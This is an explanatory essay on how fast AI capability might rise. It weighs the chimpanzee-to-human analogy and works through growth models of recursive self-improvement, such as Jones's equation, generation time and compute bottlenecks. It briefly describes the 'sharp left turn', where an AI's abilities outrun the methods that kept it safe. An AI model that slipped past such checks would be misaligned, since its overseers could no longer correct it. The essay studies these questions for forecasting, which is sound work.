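Many people expect a sudden rise in AI capability because of how humans evolved, but their argument is less compelling when we take its steps one at a time. They reason that human brains differ only slightly from chimpanzee brains, yet humans have vastly more power over the world, so a small improvement in a mind can bring an enormous gain in power. They add that AI developers will probably make such an improvement at some point, and that AI should then make a similar jump. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this argument "intuitively compelling" in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020).

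### How small was the change, and how sudden?

Human brains are three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, a modest difference by the standards of computing. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year over the last decade. Effective compute is the computing power available to AI developers, adjusted for improvements in the efficiency of their programs. At that rate, developers get a 3.5-fold increase about every six and a half months, so they have already had well over a dozen. AI improved enormously over that period, but no single increase produced a jump like the one a larger brain supposedly gave our ancestors. If such a jump is still to come, it will need some cause besides size.

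The gain in human power also came long after the brain grew, so a brain like ours was at most one ingredient.

Whether the change was sudden depends on the timescale used for comparison. In 2021 Yudkowsky described the last 10,000 years of human progress as an eyeblink in evolutionary time, and equated them with a month of AI development, or possibly an hour. Simple scaling can produce either figure. Ten thousand years is about 1/600 of the time since humans and chimpanzees separated, and the same fraction of the seventy years since AI research began is about six weeks. Ten thousand years is also about 1/380,000 of the time since the first cells, which scales to about an hour and a half. We have no good reason to prefer one of these timescales, or to think that AI development will keep evolution's proportions.

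### What natural selection rewarded

Paul Christiano gave the best-known reply to the analogy in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which Ngo quotes at length. Christiano argues that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection wasn't selecting for it. Simple changes might have made them far better at designing tools or accumulating culture, but would have done little to help them survive. When circumstances made such skills worthwhile, several of these changes could evolve in quick succession. Natural selection also acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even if their descendants gain a great deal.

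Suppose a car maker has always cared about speed but never about fuel economy. If petrol prices rise, it may halve its cars' fuel consumption within a few years, while their top speed keeps rising gradually. AI developers have always tried to make their systems useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise without a sudden jump, though still quickly. Ngo notes that even Christiano's scenario is much faster than any mainstream view predicts.

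In the simulation of brains and culture by Muthukrishna and colleagues, natural selection rewarded useful knowledge from the first generation, yet the few simulated species that developed cumulative culture did so in a runaway process. This suggests that progress can be abrupt even when selection favours the right thing throughout. But the reward was an assumption of the model, and knowledge that keeps an animal alive isn't the same as technology in general. A developer who suspects a threshold can also aim for it, which natural selection can't do.

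Ngo says Christiano's argument works only if simple changes were available that would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and if AI developers are unlikely to overlook comparable changes. He put the chances at 50% and 30% respectively, but warned that both questions are hard to pin down. If the two conditions are independent, the chance that both hold is 15%.

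Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture. He assigns a 45% probability to Christiano's explanation, that selection didn't directly favour it, and 15% to cultural skills being too complex for them to evolve. He assigns the remaining 40% to culture not being much use to a species that copies badly. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the first mistake comes on average at the tenth learner. At 95% it comes at the twentieth, and at 99% at the hundredth. Culture would therefore suddenly become useful to a species whose copying gradually improved, and the same could happen with AI.

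Developers can overlook ideas too. Many AI researchers gave up on neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. If an idea works better with more computing power, discovering it late brings a bigger jump than discovering it early, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. Developers also can't always train for the skill they want, so they may train on tasks that are easy to measure and hope other abilities follow. This is close to what natural selection did.

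On the other hand, people can make up for what an AI lacks, so a system that does 80% of a job is still worth paying for. An animal with only 80% of the skills it needs to survive will die. The economic value of AI should therefore rise more smoothly than the fitness of a species, even if some of the underlying abilities appear abruptly.

Yudkowsky accepts that natural selection didn't select for technology, but thinks this is irrelevant. He argues that a few genetic changes produced brains that were selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans but could also build nuclear power stations, so designs that generalise this widely must exist. This is a good argument that such a jump is possible, but it gives little evidence of how likely one is. Yudkowsky concedes that current training methods may instead produce systems that learn many shallow skills first. He also attributes the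 breadth of human ability to the brain, which the cultural account disputes.

### A jump that can happen only once

Yudkowsky raised the objection that a species can begin to accumulate knowledge only once. Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, makes this objection central to his case against a sudden jump. Early humans had no older civilisation to join, so they had to build their own. An AI that was somewhat better than people at learning and inventing would become a very productive part of the existing economy and have little reason to start a separate one.

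Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives a more detailed version of this argument. In a "sharp left turn", an AI's abilities would suddenly extend to many subjects at once, and the methods that had kept it safe would no longer work. People who expect one often cite human evolution as a precedent.

Pope thinks human abilities jumped because culture began to pass on some of what individuals learned. Before that, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. He supposes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one adjustment. If culture passes on just one part in 10,000 of that learning, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change. On this account, the jump didn't require a sudden improvement in the brain.

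AI developers don't waste learning in this way. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, instead of training millions of small ones and deleting them. They train each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computation than the last. If each model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the previous models together used only about 11% as much as the newest one, so reusing their work would save little. Language models also learn from centuries of human writing, so they have benefited from culture from the start.

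Pope still thinks a fast rise is possible. AI systems could contribute to AI research or seek out new training data, for example by running and analysing biology experiments in quick cycles. He expects either to produce a smaller jump than culture gave our ancestors, because neither would suddenly release a process thousands of times faster than anything before it.

### Do we know why humans jumped?

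Jan Kulveit replied in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* (2023) that other animals already had ways to pass on more than genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In two areas of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same. If passing on learning was so valuable and animals already had the means to do it, they should have evolved to rely on it much earlier.

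Kulveit suggests another possible change, that ideas themselves began to spread and evolve and soon led to great advantages such as fire and symbolic language. He imagines a world in which repeating one particular string of 128 bits, about 16 typed characters, casts a useful spell. Our ancestors might have been able to copy strings of that length for a million years before anyone stumbled on the right one, so measuring how well they copied would have given no warning of the jump in what they could do.

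The neurons are weaker evidence than they look, because an animal can have them and still be bad at copying. Even chimpanzees copied poorly in the tests by Herrmann and colleagues. But Kulveit is right that Pope's conclusion depends on knowing what caused the jump in human capabilities. Pope's mechanism also doesn't explain why growth sped up again with farming, long after people had begun to accumulate culture.

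Pope goes further and argues that if we understand the mechanism and AI lacks it, we shouldn't mention evolution when forecasting AI. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that this standard would rule out most historical comparisons. Pope has a point, because a jump with a known and unusual cause isn't evidence that intelligence tends to jump. Such a jump may still be a reason to look for similar waste elsewhere.

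AI may have at least one reserve of the kind Pope thinks it lacks, in the learning that models lose between uses. Kulveit observed that if you explained something new to GPT-4 and then opened a new chat, the new information was gone. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as frozen after training, and still list continual learning among the field's large open problems. If a million copies of a model each spend a day solving problems, much of what they work out is lost, like an animal's learning when it dies. Developers save part of it by training later models on earlier models' output and by giving systems searchable notes. It is unclear how much useful learning is still lost. If it is a lot, a way for every copy to learn from all the others could release that reserve.

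### Copying, merging and scaling

Even if accumulation can begin only once, people accumulate knowledge under limits that AI needn't share. They sleep, forget, take two decades to grow up, and die without passing on most of what they know.

Developers can copy a trained AI, and the copies can merge what they learn. When developers train a large model, many chips process different data in parallel and pool the resulting adjustments, so one model learns from all the data. People can't pool changes to their brains, so they have to put what they know into words and hope the other person understands. In 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that AI's ability to "scale and mesh" was like human communication "but squared".

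A population of artificial researchers could grow much faster than a human one. The chip industry took decades to expand its research workforce 18-fold. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, developers could run 18 times as many artificial researchers in just over a year.

These advantages have limits. A thousand copies of one model may all try the same approach and make the same mistakes. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how much identical models can gain from working together. The copies would also all have to wait for the same experiment to finish.

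A fast rise is therefore compatible with both explanations of human history. If better brains made the difference, developers may build better minds, and if shared knowledge did, AI may be able to share it much better than we can. Neither explanation guarantees a fast rise, because a better mind may be very hard to design, and sharing knowledge quickly helps little when there is nothing new to share.

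### Is intelligence mostly outside the brain?

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, took the cultural account further in his essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), arguing that most human intelligence lies outside our brains, in the language, tools and institutions that make up civilisation. He thought an AI with a superhuman brain that lived an ordinary human life would achieve little more than a clever person does. He concluded that civilisation can improve itself but an individual mind can't do so alone. He added that science has been improving its own tools for centuries, yet advances at a roughly steady rate while using ever more people and money.

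Yudkowsky replied later that year, objecting mainly that civilisation can't explain the difference between species, because a chimpanzee surrounded by human culture doesn't become a scientist. Chollet compares people with other people, whose brains are very similar, so it isn't surprising that their surroundings matter so much. Science is also an imperfect model of self-improving AI, because a better microscope doesn't give the scientist a better brain.

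A recent example that Yudkowsky liked was AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go. It learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. People had been accumulating knowledge of Go for well over two thousand years, so the program seems to show that one system can overtake a whole culture. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can simulate millions of games. A system that tried to overtake medicine in the same way would have to wait to see how real patients responded to treatment.

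A related worry is that AI systems trained on human writing can't get beyond human concepts. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier. They imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model would reach general relativity without concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. AI systems have recently produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. That counts against the idea that they can only repeat what people have written, but proving a new theorem is a smaller step than inventing calculus. If the barrier is real, AI may have to find new concepts through experiments, which take time.

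### Intelligence and power

The analogy with apes infers how much humans can do from how clever they are. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor insist on distinguishing intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans differ very little biologically from prehistoric ones, but they have enough knowledge and technology to change the planet's climate. Measured by power, we are already superintelligent compared with our ancestors.

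Narayanan and Kapoor infer that more intelligent AI needn't be more powerful, because an AI's power also depends on what people let it control. A brilliant system that can only answer questions has less direct power than a mediocre one that runs an electricity grid.

The long delay between large brains and modern technology is good evidence that intelligence and power are different, but it doesn't show that the delay would be long for AI. Early humans had to invent every tool they used, whereas an AI system connected to the internet starts out in an industrial civilisation. Companies also have commercial reasons to give capable systems access to software, money and machines. People can refuse that access, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but this works only if every company with a capable system does the same.

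### Do innovations leak?

In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how easily one AI project could use another's discoveries, which affects whether improvement would be local or dispersed. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) describes Hanson's picture of gradual progress, in which each invention is a starting point for other people's inventions, as when the steam engine built on gears and railways built on the steam engine.

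Hanson bases his view on history. He thinks innovations have spread more and more easily over time. Other apes couldn't acquire the genes for a better brain, but foragers could take up farming, and countries that wanted steam engines could buy them or hire people who knew how to build them. He expects AI projects to trade with and copy one another in the same way, and thinks a project that cut itself off would fall behind those that shared.

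Yudkowsky doubted that the important improvements would be easy to share. AI programs in 2008 stored knowledge in incompatible ways, so one project couldn't load what another's program had learned. An AI that redesigned itself might also make many advances before any rival heard about the first. Hanson replied that projects would develop common standards once there was something worth sharing.

Language has since become a common standard of a sort. Developers can train one model on examples written by another, so a rival can copy some of a model's skills without seeing its design. This supports Hanson, although copying a skill doesn't give the rival the computing power to use it on the same scale.

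The atomic bomb project shows that secrecy can both work and fail. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists rejected graphite after testing an impure sample and relied on scarce heavy water instead. But the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the American plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949, four years after the original.

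How much a leak helps rivals depends on how fast the leader is moving. If rivals can do whatever the leader could do some time ago, then:

leader's advantage = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Suppose discoveries take six months to leak. If the leader's capability doubles every two years, its lead is about 19%. If it doubles every month, the same delay gives a 64-fold lead. Hanson's history of increasing leakage is therefore evidence for dispersed improvement only if leaks speed up along with AI. Measured gaps between today's AI developers can show the current delay, but that delay could change if AI took over the research.

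### Three kinds of self-improvement

Genewein and colleagues treat the general-ability and cultural accounts, which have so far looked like rivals, as describing different ways AI could improve itself. Each way has a counterpart in human evolution.

*Genetic* self-improvement changes a system's design, including its code and chips. It corresponds most closely to the general-ability account. Humans have had little of it since *Homo sapiens* appeared, but AI developers can change a design quickly, so it could matter much more for AI.

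*Memetic* self-improvement produces something that saves effort later, such as a proof, a software tool or better training data. This is the machine version of cumulative culture. Genewein and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also mastered chess. Its design stayed the same while it learned from the games it had played. So the success Yudkowsky saw as the triumph of an individual mind also came from accumulated knowledge, built up by a single system instead of many generations of people.

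*Cooperative* self-improvement comes from specialisation. When each member of a group does what it does best, the group saves resources, which it can spend on more members and further specialisation. "Why Intelligence Paid Off in the Past" gives the example of Einstein, who couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had also had to hunt or grow his food, even with every relevant book at hand. The paper suggests that today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel, and that it is too early to say how much specialisation will add.

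The three can reinforce each other. A more efficient design makes agents cheaper to run, so the same budget can run more specialists, whose results become training data for the next model. If each kind alone raised output by 20% per round and the gains multiplied, one round would raise it by 73%. But they may share a bottleneck, because new designs, proofs and specialists are all of little use if we can't tell which are good. Genewein and colleagues warn that self-improvement could stall if nobody can reliably judge the work of systems more capable than people.

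### What each account predicts

In the table, an asterisk marks an inference from the account. The other entries are expectations that its supporters have stated themselves.

| | General ability | Culture and cooperation | All three kinds of self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Weeks or even hours, once AI can redesign itself | As fast as systems can share and test knowledge, which could be slow or very fast* | Possibly faster than exponential, but the loop may also fizzle out |
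| **Form** | Local, with one project pulling far ahead | Dispersed across many AI systems and people | Local if one company runs most of the agents, otherwise dispersed* |
| **Main bottlenecks** | Insight into how to design better minds | Accurate copying, variety among agents and ways to recognise good ideas* | Judging results, waiting for experiments and the rising difficulty of research |
| **Early signs** | One change in design improves a single system at many unrelated tasks, without extra data or computing power* | Groups that build up shared knowledge increasingly outperform the best single agent with the same computing power* | Progress of one kind, such as cheaper agents, measurably speeds up the other two* |

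## Mathematical models of recursive self-improvement

Whether self-improvement explodes or fizzles out depends on how much research the extra AI labour produces, how quickly the easier ideas run out, and how long each improvement takes to feed back into research. Many models of AI research start from an equation for the first two factors, which Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe ordinary technological progress. Ord sets out the AI version and argues that the third factor, the delay, matters more than most modellers have assumed.

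### Jones's equation with artificial researchers

Jones's equation gives the speed of technological progress:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

- *A* is the level of the technology, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises. In the AI version, *A* is the efficiency of the software, or how much work an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power.
- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
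- λ is the duplication penalty and β is the rising difficulty of ideas.

If *L* stays the same, the percentage growth of *A* slows, because ideas get harder to find. Jones suggested that technology had kept growing exponentially because the population did.

Software that can do research changes this. Let *C* be the computing power devoted to research, so that *L* = *C* × *A*. Chips that can run 1,000 artificial researchers today will run 2,000 once the software is twice as efficient. Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives:

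d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^*r*, where *r* = 1 + λ − β

Ord holds *C* constant, assuming that computing power grows much more slowly than the software improves. The outcome then depends on whether *r* is above 1, that is, whether λ is larger than β. The feedback resembles the one in Kremer's model of population, except that better technology increases the number of copies of a program instead of the number of people.

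Each doubling of *A* affects the growth rate in two ways. The additional researchers multiply it by 2^λ, and the harder ideas divide it by 2^β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the growth rate goes up by a factor of 1.52 and down by a factor of 1.32, so it ends up about 15% higher. If λ is only 0.3, the gain is a factor of 1.23 and the growth rate ends up about 7% lower. The table shows where this leads if the first doubling takes a year in each case:

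| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.3, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1.2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Second doubling takes | 10.4 months | 12 months | 12.9 months |
| Eleventh doubling takes | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Type of growth | Infinite after 7.7 years | Exponential | Slower than exponential |

When *r* is 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 7.7 years. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, called a *vertical asymptote*. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, since some limit would be reached first. The curve could still describe the early years well. In this example, *A* rises about a thousandfold in under six years, well before the asymptote.

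The first and last columns differ only in λ, and nobody has measured λ for AI research precisely enough to tell 0.3 from 0.6.

### More researchers or better ones?

Ord remarks that this is really a model of a *labour explosion* rather than an intelligence explosion. Since *A* is efficiency, the model describes ever more researchers of the same ability working on the problem. He treats it as a rough lower bound, because the AI systems could also use their time to make themselves more intelligent.

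The parts of the equation correspond fairly well to the two accounts of human history, though Ord doesn't make this connection. The cultural account concerns *L*, λ and *A*^(1−β). More copies add to *L*, and λ determines how much they help. Division of labour and good institutions would raise λ by reducing duplicated work. Accumulated knowledge appears as *A*^(1−β), since researchers build on what already exists but find further progress harder. The general-ability account is mostly about δ, the productivity of each researcher, which the model holds constant.

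We can let δ rise with *A* to see how much this omission matters. Suppose that each doubling of *A* also makes every researcher 15% more productive. This adds 0.2 to *r*, because 2^0.2 is about 1.15. The slow case in the table then has *r* at 1.1 instead of 0.9, and heads for a vertical asymptote. A modest improvement in ability could therefore turn slowing growth into an explosion, even with the same duplication penalty. But the 15% is invented, and better software need not make each researcher more able.

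Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate the ability of AI researchers from their number. They suggest multiplying the number of researchers by a measure of their capability raised to a power, γ (gamma). To measure capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Older studies of the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer imply a γ of roughly 0.15 to 0.3. At those values, a one-point improvement in ECI has the same effect as running 16% to 35% more copies.

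This exchange rate is useful, but it comes from dividing the results of two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. It also assumes that enough weaker researchers can always do the work of a better one, which fails when a problem needs an idea that the weaker researchers would never have.

### Can research absorb any number of copies?

Jones's equation also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. If λ is 0.5, multiplying their number by 2.8 billion would fit a year's progress into ten minutes. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably several times over.

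Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Examples include an accurate simulator of the factory and software that coordinates a team of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as research labour grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without starting an explosion.

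Trammell expects a large one-time gain when copies of an AI replace people, because copies should be easier to coordinate. But copies tend to share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

This is a strong objection to treating λ as constant when the number of researchers grows a million-fold, though it matters less for the first few doublings. It also makes the organisation of research a subject of research, much as writing and scientific journals were for people. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time, to see when extra agents start repeating each other's work. Fixing the time would help separate the duplication penalty from the rising difficulty of ideas, which the historical record doesn't allow.

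### Generation time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain helped with research immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a better system before it can contribute. Ord argues that the time this takes, the generation time, determines whether a vertical asymptote is possible.

Suppose that each cycle of self-improvement takes three months and doubles an AI's capability. The AI will be 16 times as capable after one year and 256 times as capable after two, which is ordinary exponential growth. Now suppose that the first cycle takes three months and each later cycle takes half as long as the one before. These times add up to six months, so infinitely many improvements would fit into that period, as in Solomonoff's explosion of speed. Capability would then pass every finite level even if each cycle added only a fixed amount instead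 of doubling it.

If improvement cycles don't get shorter, an AI's level can't become infinite in finite time, however large the finite improvement in each cycle. For example, if each three-month cycle adds the square of the current level, an AI that starts at 2 rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and passes three million within a year. If the same rule worked continuously, the level would become infinite after about six weeks. With three-month cycles, it is still finite on every date because only finitely many cycles have taken place.

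The cycles must also shrink fast enough for infinitely many of them to finish in a finite time. If they last 3, 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 months and so on, the first ten take nearly nine months and the first thousand about 22 months. The total grows without limit, so this series doesn't meet the condition.

The standard equation does not cover a kind of growth between exponential growth and a vertical asymptote, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising but *A* never becomes infinite at any particular date. In a continuous model, this occurs if d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log *A*. Ord gives the example of *A* researchers who each become slightly more productive as their number grows, perhaps because they learn from each other's work. Such growth is a narrow special case in continuous models, but it is the normal result of increasing returns when each cycle takes a fixed time.

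Accelerating growth alone doesn't show that an asymptote is coming. If AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, capability would grow faster than exponentially without approaching an asymptote.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation time can shrink to almost nothing. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but better methods for the main stage of training take months to develop, and a successor to today's chip-printing technology could take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same. In the scenario he suggests, AI gradually shortens the generation time, which speeds up growth until the cycles can't get any shorter. Growth then continues at a fast but steady exponential rate before levelling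 off. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's worth of progress every year.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes the delay between a gain in capability and the resulting gain in research productivity. This delay is more useful to measure than the time between model releases, because a new model doesn't speed up research until researchers use it.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers whether training times would prevent such an explosion. Training a new generation of AI could take months, but more efficient methods could shorten this. If training becomes twice as efficient, developers can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time, but they can't get the full benefit of both.

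### Does research run out of computing power?

Even with short cycles and good coordination, AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a week, ten times as many researchers may still run only 100. But better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully and need fewer.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which describes how easily labour can replace computing power in research. If wages rise by 1% compared with the price of computing, and companies respond by using 2% more computing power per worker, σ is 2. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers while the supply of chips stays fixed, and ask when software progress would become explosive:

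| Elasticity of substitution | What an explosion requires | If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ greater than β | Explosion |
| σ exactly 1 | λ × labour's weight in research greater than β | No explosion if labour's weight is half, since 0.3 is less than 0.4 |
| σ below 1 | β below 0, so that ideas get *easier* to find | No explosion |

The first row is the same as Ord's condition. Whitfill and Wu consider the condition in the last row fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI.

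They estimated σ from the spending choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers depending on how they measured computing. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which makes an explosion possible. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The answers differ because computing became much cheaper compared with wages, while the largest models grew so fast that a full-sized experiment became more expensive.

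These results are hard to choose between because there are only 27 observations and some of the figures are guesses. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. This fixes the number of full-sized experiments in advance, although that number is central to the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. The estimate of σ could change a great deal if the true ratio changed over time, but a different constant ratio would not affect it.

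Computing power could also limit how much a discovery helps. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past software improvements worked best on large models. Suppose, as an extreme case, that capability depends only on the smaller of software quality and training scale. If both are at 10, doubling software quality achieves nothing until developers can train on a larger scale. But developers may have found methods suited to large models because they were already planning to build such models. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different methods.

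AI may also speed up only some parts of AI development. Suppose that two stages of training each use 50 units of computing power, and AI makes the second stage a hundred times as efficient. The total falls from 100 to 50.5, so training becomes about twice as efficient. Even if the second stage used no computing power, the total would only fall to 50. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", which could look like the start of an intelligence explosion and then stop.

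### Is software improving faster than research effort grows?

We don't need to know λ and β separately to find out whether *r* is above 1. When technology grows at a steady rate, Jones's equation implies that:

λ ÷ β = growth rate of technology ÷ growth rate of research effort

If software efficiency doubles every six months while research effort doubles every year, λ is twice β, and the loop can accelerate after full automation.

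Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. This is a compromise between eight months for training efficiency to double, which leaves out improvements made after training, and about four months for the cost of running models to halve, which partly reflects cheaper hardware. Forethought uses the number of researchers in the field as a proxy for research effort, and concludes that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which would mean that λ is larger than β.

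Cunningham and colleagues also count experimental computing as research effort, which makes their result less favourable to an explosion. They take staff, computing power and software efficiency all to be roughly tripling every year, so λ ÷ β comes out at 1, on the borderline. Their estimate of λ ÷ β differs from Forethought's partly because the two define effort differently. Forethought credits researchers with progress that may have depended on the rapid growth in chips. If that growth was essential, adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve less than Forethought's figures suggest.

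### Adding chips and the wider economy

An intelligence explosion could draw on more than software progress. AI could also design better chips and earn money to buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes both of these kinds of feedback. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years.

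*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, calculates that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and that automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods and services.

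The returns to research on chips were still very high, even though ideas became harder to find. Progress came to require more than 18 times as many researchers, which is about four doublings of effort, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled some twenty times.

The 13% figure depends on how well plentiful AI work can substitute for scarce human work. Davidson and colleagues assume that σ between tasks is 1, which rules out a severe bottleneck. If σ is lower, the tasks that only people can do hold back everything else, and growth trails off. They show that automating the remaining tasks fast enough can overcome this, so the *speed* of automation may matter more than reaching any particular percentage. They also note that an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to explode. The six-year figure leaves out these bottlenecks. It is also the time until infinite growth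 in a continuous model, so Ord's argument about generation time applies to it as well.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough, subjective probabilities that each kind of feedback would be enough on its own to keep progress accelerating: 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The order makes sense, because producing more chips of an existing design doesn't require new ideas. But building factories takes years, so the feedback most likely to sustain acceleration also takes the longest to complete each cycle.

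### How strong is the loop today?

Most of these models describe what would happen once AI had taken over some or all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop is strong enough to sustain an acceleration now, without more staff or chips. They multiply three quantities:

λ ÷ β × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI capability

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. The first quantity is about 1, as above. They estimate the third at 6.5, which means that doubling software efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

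Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold of 15% per ECI point with a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff said that AI had made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 ECI points between early 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was still in doubt, and the release of Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well below the threshold. They also think the staff very likely overestimated the gain, and that even a true fourfold gain in people's productivity would increase total research effort less than fourfold, because research also needs computing power.

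However, the 9% is an average, and they believe the effect has been growing. If all the benefit had come from the last eight points, each of those would have added 19%, which is above the threshold.

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, writing on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026, is much more sceptical. He says the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He emphasises how much help AI still needs with real research. OpenAI's models completed unaided only 86% of the company's internal research tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes, and 80% of those that would have taken around 15 minutes. Extrapolating from standard tests would suggest that recent models could complete 80% of tasks that take a person about four hours, though Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable.

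By Cunningham's figures, the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times as strong. Most of the difference could come from the second quantity, the effect of AI on research effort. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed technical workers, whose own estimates of their gain ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold. Spreading each estimate over the same 16 points, as a rough comparison, gives:

| Gain in productivity over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop must become |
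|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 9% | 1.7 times |
| Twofold | 4.4% | 3.5 times |
| 1.4-fold | 2.1% | 7 times |

With METR's lowest figure, the shortfall is within Naam's range, so his claim is reasonable if AI helps researchers much less than Anthropic's staff believe. But all of these productivity figures are self-reported, and people can badly misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

The first quantity is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year, but the estimates they list range from 2.5-fold for large models to tenfold when all kinds of software improvement are included. If the tenfold figure is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% from Anthropic's survey. With the 2.5-fold figure, the threshold rises to about 18%.

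Better data on how companies use their computing power would help show how close they are to a self-sustaining loop. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the effect of capability on research effort is γ multiplied by the share of research spending used to run AI researchers. For the loop to sustain itself, that share must reach about half if γ is 0.3, and nearly all if γ is 0.15. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Growth from 0.5% to 50% would bring the share to about the level required when γ is 0.3, while growth from 0.01% to 1% would leave it far below, but companies don't publish the figures.

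Even an accurate measurement would show only how strong the loop is now. Ord points out that a loop can be weak now and strengthen later, or accelerate for a while and then stall. He therefore recommends also tracking how the strength changes, and suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

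## Single AI systems, groups of agents and automated AI research

Nobody has measured λ, the duplication penalty, precisely for AI research, but developers can run an experiment that historians can't, by giving the same problem to one AI agent and then to a team of copies. An agent is a language model working in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a search or editing a file, then uses the result to select the next one.

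Comparing a team of agents with a single agent is fair only if both get the same computing power. A team of four that uses four times as much as the single agent may do better because of the extra computation, just as a student given four hours for an exam would probably beat an equally good student given one.

### One agent against a team

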